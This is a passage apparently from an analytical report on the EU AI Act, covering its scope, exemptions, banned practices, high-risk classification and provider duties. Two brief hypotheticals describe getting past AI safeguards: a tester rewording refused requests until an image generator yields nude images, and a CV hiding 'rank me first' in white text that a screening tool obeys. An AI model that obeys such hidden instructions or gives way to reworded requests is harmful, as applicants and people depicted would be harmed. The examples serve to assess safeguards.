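Laux and colleagues also doubt the confidence argument, objecting that the Commission took "trustworthy" to mean that experts find a system's risks acceptable. The 2021 proposal banned practices with "unacceptable" risks and required that any risks left in a high-risk system be "acceptable". Article 9 of the final Act keeps that requirement. The provider, which has an interest in selling the system, usually judges whether it is met.

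Somebody has to decide how many qualified applicants the CV tool may wrongly reject. Engineers can measure the number, but whether it is tolerable is a value judgement in which applicants have no say, so they could reasonably distrust a tool that passes. They might also trust an untrustworthy tool. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which people trusted an AI-assisted care plan more when they heard that a human was still involved. A provider could exploit that reaction by adding a human reviewer who in practice approves everything.

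Their evidence came from a search for papers on AI, trust and public services, which found 541. Only nine of the empirical papers met all their criteria, and none of the nine had participants from the EU. The researchers concluded that the Act was unlikely to create trust by itself. Openness doesn't reliably create trust either. When Britain began to publish detailed annual reports on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists seems to have grown.

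Most of this concerns public services, where people often can't choose another provider, and it predates the final Act. A defender could also point out that all product safety law works by acceptable risk. Passengers have no say in how strong a lift cable should be, but they trust lifts because lifts very rarely fall. The Act might slowly earn trust in the same way, through fewer failures. The German investment experiment gives this some support, since news that the adviser had made or lost money changed people's trust far more than a certificate did. But a biased ranking, unlike a falling lift, usually doesn't make the news.

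Karin Väyrynen and colleagues are more hopeful. In a passage that the European Parliamentary Research Service quotes, they argue that the Act "sets guardrails, not barriers" for AI projects. They suggest that it could encourage reliable systems, increase public trust and give firms enough legal clarity to innovate with confidence. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) also said that a single European framework strengthens public trust. Their answers are better evidence of their own attitude to the Act than of the public's, because they were describing what they think the public feels.

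Legal clarity is probably the stronger half of the Väyrynen argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a label. A hospital's lawyers may approve a purchase once they know which documents to ask for, whatever the patients think of AI. The label experiments give only patchy support to the other half, which is a prediction about the public.

### Confidence that nobody has earned

Civil society organisations complain that the Act lets too many companies check their own work, and this applies especially to the CE marking. For most uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The marking will therefore be the maker's own claim, as it is on a toy, and buyers may not realise this.

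Tausch and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding from the early years of online shopping. A seal vouched for a website's business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study on AI labels, one participant wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

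If seals work mainly when people trust the issuer, buyers may give the marking little weight once they understand that providers award it to their own tools. Others may trust it a lot because they wrongly think an authority has examined the tool. Outside assessment would help only in part, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and Laux and colleagues warn that such bodies may be lenient with clients to win repeat business.

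Self-assessment offers some assurance, because a provider that falsely declares conformity breaks the law and risks a fine. How much the fine deters false declarations depends on how likely providers are to be caught. Market surveillance authorities could make the marking more reliable by testing marked tools and naming the ones that fail, although the first few announcements would probably make people trust AI less.

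## Who and what the Act covers, exempts and bans

A provider has to check its tool only if the tool meets Article 3's definition of an AI system. The definition is long, and companies have argued about it since 2021.

### Three programs and seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements, which can be tested on three programs. An employer's spreadsheet uses a formula to calculate a 5% staff bonus on sales above €10,000. A bank's credit-scoring model, built from the records of 50,000 past loans, estimates whether an applicant will repay. An airline's chatbot uses a language model to answer passengers' questions.

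| Element | Spreadsheet formula | Credit-scoring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works with some autonomy | Doubtful: its author fixed every step | Yes: nobody specifies the score | Yes |
| May adapt after release (optional) | No | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Has an objective, stated or implied | Yes | Yes: to separate good borrowers from bad | Yes: to give useful answers |
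| Infers how to produce its output | No | Yes, as it learned from past loans | Yes |
| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | A payment figure | A prediction | Content |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The formula doesn't meet the inference requirement, because a person wrote the whole rule. Most of the definition's other elements exclude very little. A program can have enough autonomy even if somebody types in all its inputs, and the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Commission also counts inference that happens while developers are building a system, so the bank's model qualifies even if it never changes once in use. A program without machine learning can also qualify, such as an early medical program that reasons from rules supplied by doctors.

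### The complaint about ordinary software

The Commission's 2021 draft counted statistical methods and search techniques as AI. DIGITALEUROPE and other industry groups objected that this would cover ordinary software, and Parliament and the Council narrowed the definition. Companies still worried about the word "infers" in the new definition, because much business software estimates something.

In its guidelines, the European Commission excludes standard spreadsheets without AI features, sales dashboards, and simple predictions such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. It also excludes machine learning that only speeds up an established calculation, for example in a weather simulation. It says the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, which is true apart from the light duty on staff knowledge.

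This should reassure a firm that sells accounting software, but it helps the bank less. Many lenders use logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that gives each fact about an applicant a weight and turns the total into a probability of default. The guidelines list logistic regression among the methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing", and treat long use as a sign that a system is not AI. But that passage is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. Elsewhere, they describe learning from labelled examples as a standard AI technique, and the bank built its model this way.

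The narrower reading of the exclusion is more convincing. Parliament and the Council put credit scoring on the high-risk list, and this would have achieved little if lenders could avoid the rules by using an older method. An applicant who is wrongly refused suffers the same harm whichever method the bank used. Still, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

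The Commission's guidance is also unclear about search methods. It lists them among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that works by searching through possible moves. The Commission says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that a complete list of the systems it covers is impossible. Its examples are therefore useful to a company with a borderline product, but they don't give it a firm answer.

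### Companies outside the EU

The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. A Californian company that sells a CV-screening tool to a Spanish employer therefore has the same duties as a competitor in Madrid. The Act also covers companies that develop a system only for their own use in the EU.

Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Suppose a Dutch firm hires a recruitment agency in India, which runs a CV-screening tool on its own computers and emails back a shortlist. The Act covers both the agency and the tool's provider, even though nobody has sold the tool in Europe. Without this rule, the Dutch firm could avoid the Act by sending the work abroad.

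The provider may not know where the shortlist went. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which would protect a provider that had no reason to expect its output to be used there, but Article 2 requires only that the output "is used" in the EU. A court could use the recital to read the article more narrowly. Even where the law is clear, authorities will struggle to act against a foreign company with no office or assets in Europe.

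The Act's ban on social scoring applies to the EU market and to use in the EU, so a European company may build such a system for sale to a government outside the EU. Amnesty International criticised this in December 2023 as a double standard that lets European firms profit from technology the EU considers too harmful for its own residents.

### What is exempt

The widest exemption is for systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on the system's purpose rather than on who sells or uses it, so a private contractor can benefit as well as an army. The exemption ends when the purpose changes, so the Act applies if a police force uses the army's target-recognition software to watch crowds. The Act also covers products sold for both military and civilian purposes.

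The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a start-up can experiment in its laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements. This second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try its CV tool on real applicants needs another legal route, and the Act provides some supervised ones.

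The exemption for private use covers only the user, so companies that supply the AI keep their duties. Foreign public authorities and international organisations are exempt when they use AI under agreements with the EU or its member states to cooperate on policing and justice, provided they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights.

The exemption for free and open-source systems covers little. Article 2(12) excludes high-risk systems, banned practices and systems with transparency duties from it, and the Act places few duties on other systems. For a volunteer who publishes a spam filter, the exemption removes only the duty on staff knowledge of AI. A volunteer who publishes a CV-screening tool can still be a provider with the full set of high-risk duties. Open-source general-purpose models have a separate and more useful exemption.

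### The banned practices

Article 5 now contains ten bans, eight from the original Act and two from the 2026 amendment. The wording comes from the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Banned practice | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must distort their decisions and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting weakness due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
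| Social scoring | Only if people suffer in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by scraping the internet or CCTV | Only untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data remains legal, as does some police work |
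| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three exceptions |
| Making realistic intimate images, video or audio of a person without consent (2026) | Covers providers of general tools only if safeguards are inadequate |
| Making child sexual abuse material (2026) | Same limit for providers; authorities and testers may have a legal defence |

Several of these bans depend on a single qualifying word. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from a man's age, address and personality, that he will steal a car. If a detective already has verifiable facts linking him to a theft, software may support the detective's assessment. The word "solely" therefore permits some systems that combine a profile with one or two other facts, and the courts must decide which ones.

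*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) announced guidance on the Act's original bans two days after they took effect. The examples in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites* include employers who use AI to track their staff's emotions and websites that use it to trick users into spending money. An authority would find the emotion tracking much easier to prove than the trickery.

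Suppose a call centre uses software to detect irritation in its agents' voices. The authority must show that the software is an AI system, that it infers emotions, that this happens in the workplace, and that there is no medical or safety reason for it, but it doesn't have to show that any agent suffered. If the software listens only to customers, the ban doesn't apply, because customers are not at work. The ban probably also doesn't cover software that judges an agent's mood from the wording of emails, because the Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

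Now suppose a shopping chatbot invents a deadline to push customers into a subscription. The authority must prove a longer chain:

1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably weakening people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People took a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
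4. This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The false deadline meets the first condition. The third is harder to prove because nobody can observe what a customer would have done without the deadline, though the shop's records may help if it tested the chatbot with and without it. The case may fail on the fourth condition, since an unwanted €40 subscription is probably not significant harm, whereas a loan that ruins a family would be. Ordinary consumer law does not require such serious harm, so it will often work better against everyday tricks.

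### The bans added in 2026

Parliament and the Council agreed on the new bans after worldwide anger over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Until then, EU law had dealt with deepfakes mainly through privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law".

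The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. It does not cover cartoons or edits that expose no more of the body, such as a change of background. Consent is no defence for child sexual abuse material, but police investigators and people who test a system's safeguards may have a legal right to generate it.

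An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal to sell unless it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. General image generators were harder to legislate for, because almost any powerful one could produce such pictures. The new Article 5(1a) bans selling a general tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

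According to the recitals, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers can clean the training data, train a model to refuse, filter requests and results, or detect abusive users. They must also fix weaknesses they observe or others report.

Suppose a tester asks an image generator for a nude picture of a politician. The generator refuses, but produces the picture in 30 of 100 attempts once the tester rewords the request. This outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, so the provider will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate. If the tester succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it is less clear whether they are. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce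 its likelihood, and neither sets a maximum rate. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Open-source models are also harder to correct after release. A company that runs its generator through a website can quickly block a user or add a filter, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the recitals, this difference affects which corrections count as reasonable. That is fair to developers, but it means that those who release open-source models have to do the least, even though abuse of their models is the hardest to stop.

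Some of the tools are already on public platforms. The Next Web describes an investigation by AI Forensics, a non-profit group, into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and small hosted applications called Spaces. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited moderated their output. The Next Web argues that bans on apps miss the models underneath, which is partly right. A bare model file is not an AI system, and the person who uploaded it may be anonymous. But a Space that anyone can use through a web page looks like an AI system, and Article 2(12) keeps open-source systems within the ban.

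Among users, the new bans also apply only to deployers, which excludes people acting privately. A teenager at home who makes a nude image of a classmate therefore seems to fall outside the AI Act, though criminal law may still apply. The Act targets the supply of tools that make such images.

That supply had barely changed on the day the bans began. Research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Most of the sites had therefore not left voluntarily, though a count on the first day can't show that enforcement has failed. The Commission began with the companies that lead users to the sites. The European Commission's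 *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act.

### Live facial recognition by police

Civil society organisations' most serious criticism of the Act is about what it lets governments do. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the final text a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, and Amnesty International had campaigned for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. Parliament voted for one in June 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions in the negotiations that followed.

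Police may use real-time biometric identification in public places to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes listed in Annex II that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and may look only for specific people. Nobody may take a decision that harms a person legally based only on a match.

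Governments argue that police need this technology in urgent cases, such as after a kidnapping. The Council said in December 2023 that it wanted law enforcement authorities to remain able to use AI in their vital work.

Critics answer that a camera can find one face only by scanning everyone's. If cameras at a railway station scan 100,000 people a day for one suspect and wrongly match one innocent face in 10,000, police get about ten false alerts a day, even if the suspect never passes through. People who expect cameras to identify them may also stay away from a demonstration. Amnesty said in 2023 that no safeguards could prevent the harm to human rights.

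EDRi and its allies also fear that the exceptions will encourage governments that had no law permitting live recognition to pass one. A defender of the Act can reply that it forbids police to use live recognition until their country has passed such a law, and that it adds conditions many national laws would not have contained. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger will depend on how many governments legislate.

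The word "live" matters as much as the exceptions, because the ban does not apply if police record a crowd and identify people later. The system is then only high-risk, though a protester who fears a fine may find later identification just as frightening. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, so using live recognition for this would be illegal. EDRi and other civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system worked fast enough to count as live. The Act partly supports them, because it counts "limited short delays" as live to stop police from getting round the ban, but it doesn't say how short the delays must be.

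The ban is also limited to use for law enforcement. Companies may sell live recognition systems, and a supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls under the GDPR instead.

### National security and borders

None of these conditions applies if a government uses facial recognition exclusively for national security. Governments base this exemption on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Recital 24 adds that national security work has particular operational needs and its own national rules. The exemption also has a practical reason, since an intelligence service that registered its tools would reveal them to the people it was watching.

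EDRi objects that a government could relabel ordinary surveillance as national security and escape the Act. The Court of Justice gave this objection some weight in a 2020 case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, when it held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. But that case concerned duties on telephone and internet companies to keep customers' data, which the Court distinguished from what a state does directly. An intelligence service that runs its own system therefore has a stronger claim to the exemption than a government that makes private companies carry out the surveillance.

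The exemption also covers only systems used "exclusively" for the exempt purposes, and ordinary policing does not qualify. But nobody outside the government has to confirm that a system qualifies. A security service need not register the system or tell the AI Act's supervisors about it, so a system wrongly treated as exempt may never come to light. An independent national body could check these decisions in secret, which would address much of this weakness without exposing operations, but the Act does not require one.

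In migration control, the Act mostly regulates uses that campaigners wanted it to ban. Lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers and tools that help examine asylum claims count as high-risk. The ban on inferring emotions covers only work and education, so a border guard may use software that is supposed to detect lying from a traveller's face. The ban on predicting crime does not stop an authority from estimating whether someone will overstay a visa. Recital 19 also excludes border control areas from the public places where the limits on live facial recognition apply.

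Even the high-risk rules are lighter for border and migration control. Authorities register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Two people must normally confirm a match from a biometric identification system, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. AI in the EU's large migration and security databases has until the end of 2030 to comply if it was in service before August 2027.

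Governments argue that smugglers could learn to evade these systems if information about them were public. The longer deadline reflects how many national authorities depend on the databases. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes Access Now and EDRi, replied in March 2024 that the Act had created a separate and weaker set of rules for people who migrate. The governments' argument is reasonable for keeping the details of a risk model secret, but weaker for hiding that the model exists. An asylum seeker who doesn't know that software assessed their claim can hardly challenge the result, and may have left the country before anyone finds a mistake.

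## How a system is classed as high-risk

A provider uses Article 6 of the Act to determine whether its system is high-risk. Much of what the Act costs a company depends on this classification.

The provider makes this decision itself, before it puts the system on the market. It has up to five questions to answer:

1. Is the system a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product?
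2. If so, does that law require an outside body to assess the product? If the answer is yes again, the system is high-risk.
3. Does the provider intend the system for a use on the Annex III list? If not, and the product route doesn't apply either, the system is not high-risk.
4. If the use is on the list, does the system profile people? If it does, it is high-risk.
5. If it profiles nobody, does it perform only a minor task of a kind that Article 6(3) describes? If so, it is exempt. Otherwise it is high-risk.

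The exemption in the last question applies only to systems on the Annex III list. A system that is high-risk because of the product it is part of stays high-risk, however small its task.

### Products and their safety components

Suppose a lift manufacturer fits a camera whose AI recognises people in the doorway and stops the doors from closing on them. This system is high-risk because it is there to prevent injuries and EU law requires an outside body to take part in assessing every lift. The same manufacturer sells software that learns when office workers arrive and sends empty lifts down to meet them. That software is not high-risk, because if it fails, people only wait longer.

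The original Act was less clear about the second system. It defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it didn't explain what a safety function was. According to recital 7 of the 2026 amendment, this left providers unsure and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the amendment, a component therefore has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) adds that a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety matters such as convenience, efficiency or quality control.

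However, a manufacturer can't avoid the rules just by calling its software a convenience. Under Article 6(1b) in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. If the lift software also controls how sharply the lift brakes, a fault could throw passengers to the floor, so the software is a safety component even though the manufacturer only wanted quicker journeys. The amendment therefore narrows the category less than recital 7 suggests, and providers and authorities will probably argue more about the possible effects of a failure than about the provider's intentions.

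Parliament and the Council also limited which outside assessments make a system high-risk. Some products need one only because their radio signals might interfere with other equipment, and since July 2026 that no longer makes the AI inside them high-risk. Other product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under Recital 20, manufacturers keep that choice when their products contain high-risk AI, so a system can be high-risk without being assessed by an outside body. Machinery makers use the same test to classify their systems, although their detailed requirements will come from machinery law.

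### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III covers systems that may never be part of a physical product. It names eight areas and, within each, particular uses.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating in exams |
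| Employment | Recruiting; evaluating workers or giving them tasks based on their behaviour |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring people's credit; pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum claims |
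| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing how people vote |

The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so a system is not high-risk merely because somebody uses it in a school or a police station. The Commission can add a use by delegated act, but only within the list's eight areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It could not add AI companion apps, however harmful they turned out to be, because companionship falls outside those areas. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to include them.

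The new definition of a safety component also affects the entry on critical infrastructure, which uses the same term. Software that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity is no longer listed, unless a fault could endanger people, for example by letting untreated water through.

Whether a use is on the list depends largely on how the provider describes the system. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The European Commission says in its draft that one line in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the rules. If a company sells an office assistant built on a language model and its website shows the assistant sorting job applicants, a clause that forbids use in recruitment will not keep the assistant off the list.

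Under the draft, the Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk even without the demonstration if the company presents it as suitable for almost any task, does not consistently rule out the listed uses, and could foresee them. Many general chatbots might fit that description. Their providers have some grounds to object, because the Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the draft partly blurs that distinction. If a provider clearly rules out recruitment but an employer still turns the assistant into a CV-ranking tool, the employer can take on the provider's duties.

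Having a recruiter review every ranking doesn't change a hiring tool's risk class. In the Commission's view, the class depends only on the tool's intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

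| Condition | Qualifies | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling papers in a visa file as more or less useful |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
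| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The European Commission says a system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, because there is no separate test of how dangerous the system is. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also looks at connected systems together, so a provider can't divide a CV-ranking tool into four modules, such as one that extracts qualifications and another that compares them with the job, and then claim that each module performs a narrow task.

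The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or finances. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction about them. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A streaming service profiles its customers when it predicts which films they will like, but recommending films is not on the list.

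A system may profile people other than those it seems to be about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. This would normally qualify under the third condition, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. It is high-risk because that evaluation counts as profiling the recruiters.

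### Two CV tools and two credit models

Suppose the software company sells a basic version of its CV tool that reads CVs in any layout and copies each applicant's education, jobs and languages into the same database fields. Recruitment is on the list, so the company must check whether the exception applies. The tool is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not evaluate applicants. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page in its online guide to the Act, reaches the same result for a similar tool. However, it mistakenly cites point (d) of Article 6(3), on preparatory tasks, instead of point (a), on narrow procedural tasks.

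The full version scores applicants and shows the recruiter the five with the highest scores. It uses personal data to evaluate people, which is profiling, and its rankings strongly affect who gets an interview. It is high-risk even if the recruiter can ignore the ranking.

The difficult cases lie between these two versions. The Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database "that can be searched by recruiters". It counts a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the tool finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt tool's database for accountants with five years' experience also gets a list of matching people. The best test is probably whether the software evaluates candidates. A search that returns every CV with "accountant" in the job field doesn't, but one that puts the most promising accountants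 at the top does. A provider could therefore make an exempt tool high-risk with a routine update to its search function.

A bank's model that estimates whether a person will repay a loan is high-risk, because this use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the model profiles the applicant. A model that scores companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, because the list covers only the credit of individuals. The European Commission says this is true even when a company's owner personally backs the loan.

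The draft is less consistent about sole traders, who run a business without forming a company. It says they are natural persons even in their commercial activity, but in its example, a system that scores a sole trader doesn't evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A lender that scores sole traders on business data alone could therefore cite the same paragraph to argue that its system does or doesn't evaluate natural persons.

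### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Researchers have since tried to check this by classifying real systems.

The first large attempt to classify systems was *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German initiative appliedAI. It covered 106 systems that companies use in functions such as personnel and production. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk and left the other 40% undecided, so the high-risk share of the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The undecided cases included systems in employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The study used the draft texts of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, which were still negotiating, so it is better evidence of how hard those drafts were to apply than of how many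 systems are high-risk under the final Act. The sample was also not random. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), the systems came from a library of AI uses that appliedAI had published after a project with Germany's economics ministry.

A larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final Act to classify 2,451 AI uses at 628 German start-ups from public descriptions. A language model helped to classify each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The study then gave each start-up the class of its riskiest use.

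| Result | Start-ups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | Not counted |

The high-risk share of the whole sample would be about 23% if none of the 69 unclassified start-ups were high-risk, and about 34% if all of them were. Both figures are well above the Commission's range, and the institute concludes that the 2021 estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups.

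The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted companies with at least one high-risk application. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each of the 142 companies with a high-risk use had only one, those uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451, which is within the Commission's range. If most of their uses were high-risk, the share could exceed 20%. The study shows that about a quarter of these start-ups will probably have to meet the high-risk requirements for something they sell, but not that the Commission was wrong about applications. Start-ups are also only part of the economy, and much of the AI inside large firms does routine work.

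The share of undecided cases fell from 40% in the first study to 11% in the second, but the samples and methods differed too much to attribute the fall to the final text of the Act. The institute finished its analysis before the Commission published its draft guidelines, and it expected the 2026 amendment to change only the timetable. The final amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which may slightly reduce the number of start-ups with high-risk systems.

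### Companies that aren't sure

Companies complain that they can't tell which rules apply to them. The best evidence on this comes from *Self-Service or Not?*, for which Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's definitions, bans and high-risk rules. They tested it with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real project from their own work while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone. Users had trouble with the legal definitions and with what the Act covers, but plain explanations and worked examples helped considerably. These employees could turn to specialists within their company, so a small firm would probably find the task harder.

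Article 6 required the Commission to provide such examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May, more than three months late, and opened them to a five-week consultation, according to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. If it does, companies will have about eleven months to use the guidelines before the Annex III rules apply.

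Like the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the final version will not be binding. It should still help, because market surveillance authorities will probably follow it and because dozens of examples are easier to apply than four abstract conditions. The draft's mistakes about CV databases and sole traders suggest that some borderline cases will remain unclear.

### Companies that decide for themselves

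Civil society organisations worry more about providers that decide in their own favour than about honest providers that are unsure how to classify a system. High-risk status is expensive, nobody has to approve a provider's claim to an exemption, and the conditions for one are vague enough to allow a generous interpretation. A provider of recruitment software could call its ranking of applicants a preparatory task, and the applicants would have no way of knowing.

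The Act was originally designed to make such decisions visible. A provider that claims the exception must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and show them to the authorities on request. It must also register the system in a public EU database. Registration makes the written reasons more useful, because an authority is unlikely to ask for them if it doesn't know the system exists.

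In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete the registration duty and keep only the written assessment. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the change, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The case for deletion is that these systems are by definition harmless, and a company that sells software for scheduling interviews gains nothing by filling in a public form about it.

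Opponents replied that nobody had checked whether these systems were harmless. Civil society organisations wrote to legislators in February 2026 asking them to restore the duty, and BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors took the same position. So did the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, broadly supported the Commission's proposal but thought that a provider's decision to exempt itself should not remain purely internal.

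The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept the duty to register but shortened the form. In recital 22 of the amendment, they call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but say that it should be simpler and more proportionate. This was a sensible compromise, because most of the benefit comes from knowing that a system exists and who sells it, and a provider can give that information on a short form with little effort.

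The register will still miss some of the providers that worry campaigners most. It covers those that accept that Annex III lists their system's use and then claim the exception. A provider that calls its CV-ranking tool "workforce analytics" and maintains that it has nothing to do with recruitment will neither register it nor write an assessment. An authority would have to find that tool another way, perhaps through its advertising or a complaint from a rejected applicant.

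## What a provider must do before and after selling a high-risk system

Once the company accepts that its CV-ranking tool is high-risk, it must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and set up the quality management system that Article 17 describes. The table shows how each duty applies to the tool, in order, using the amended text from Osborne Clarke. The failures it lists are hypothetical.

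| Duty | What goes in | What record comes out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, including from misuse | A file of risks, measures and remaining risk | The file covers crashes but not the chance that the tool ranks mothers lower |
| Data governance (10) | Training and test data, their origin and their gaps | A description of the data and the checks for bias | Nine in ten of the successful applicants in the training data are men |
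| Technical documentation (11) | The design, the tests and their results | A file from which an authority can check the tool | The file describes last year's version |
| Logging (12) | Events that the tool records automatically | Logs, kept for at least six months | Nobody can tell which version ranked an applicant |
| Instructions (13) | Purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses | Instructions for employers | They don't mention that the tool reads Polish CVs badly |
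| Human oversight (14) | Controls that let a recruiter understand and overrule the tool | A description of those controls | The recruiter sees five names and can't open the other CVs |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Tests with ordinary errors and deliberate attacks | Accuracy figures in the instructions | An applicant hides the words "rank me first" in white text, and the tool obeys |
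| Quality management (17) | Responsibilities and procedures for all of this | Written policies | The engineer who ran the bias tests leaves and nobody takes over |

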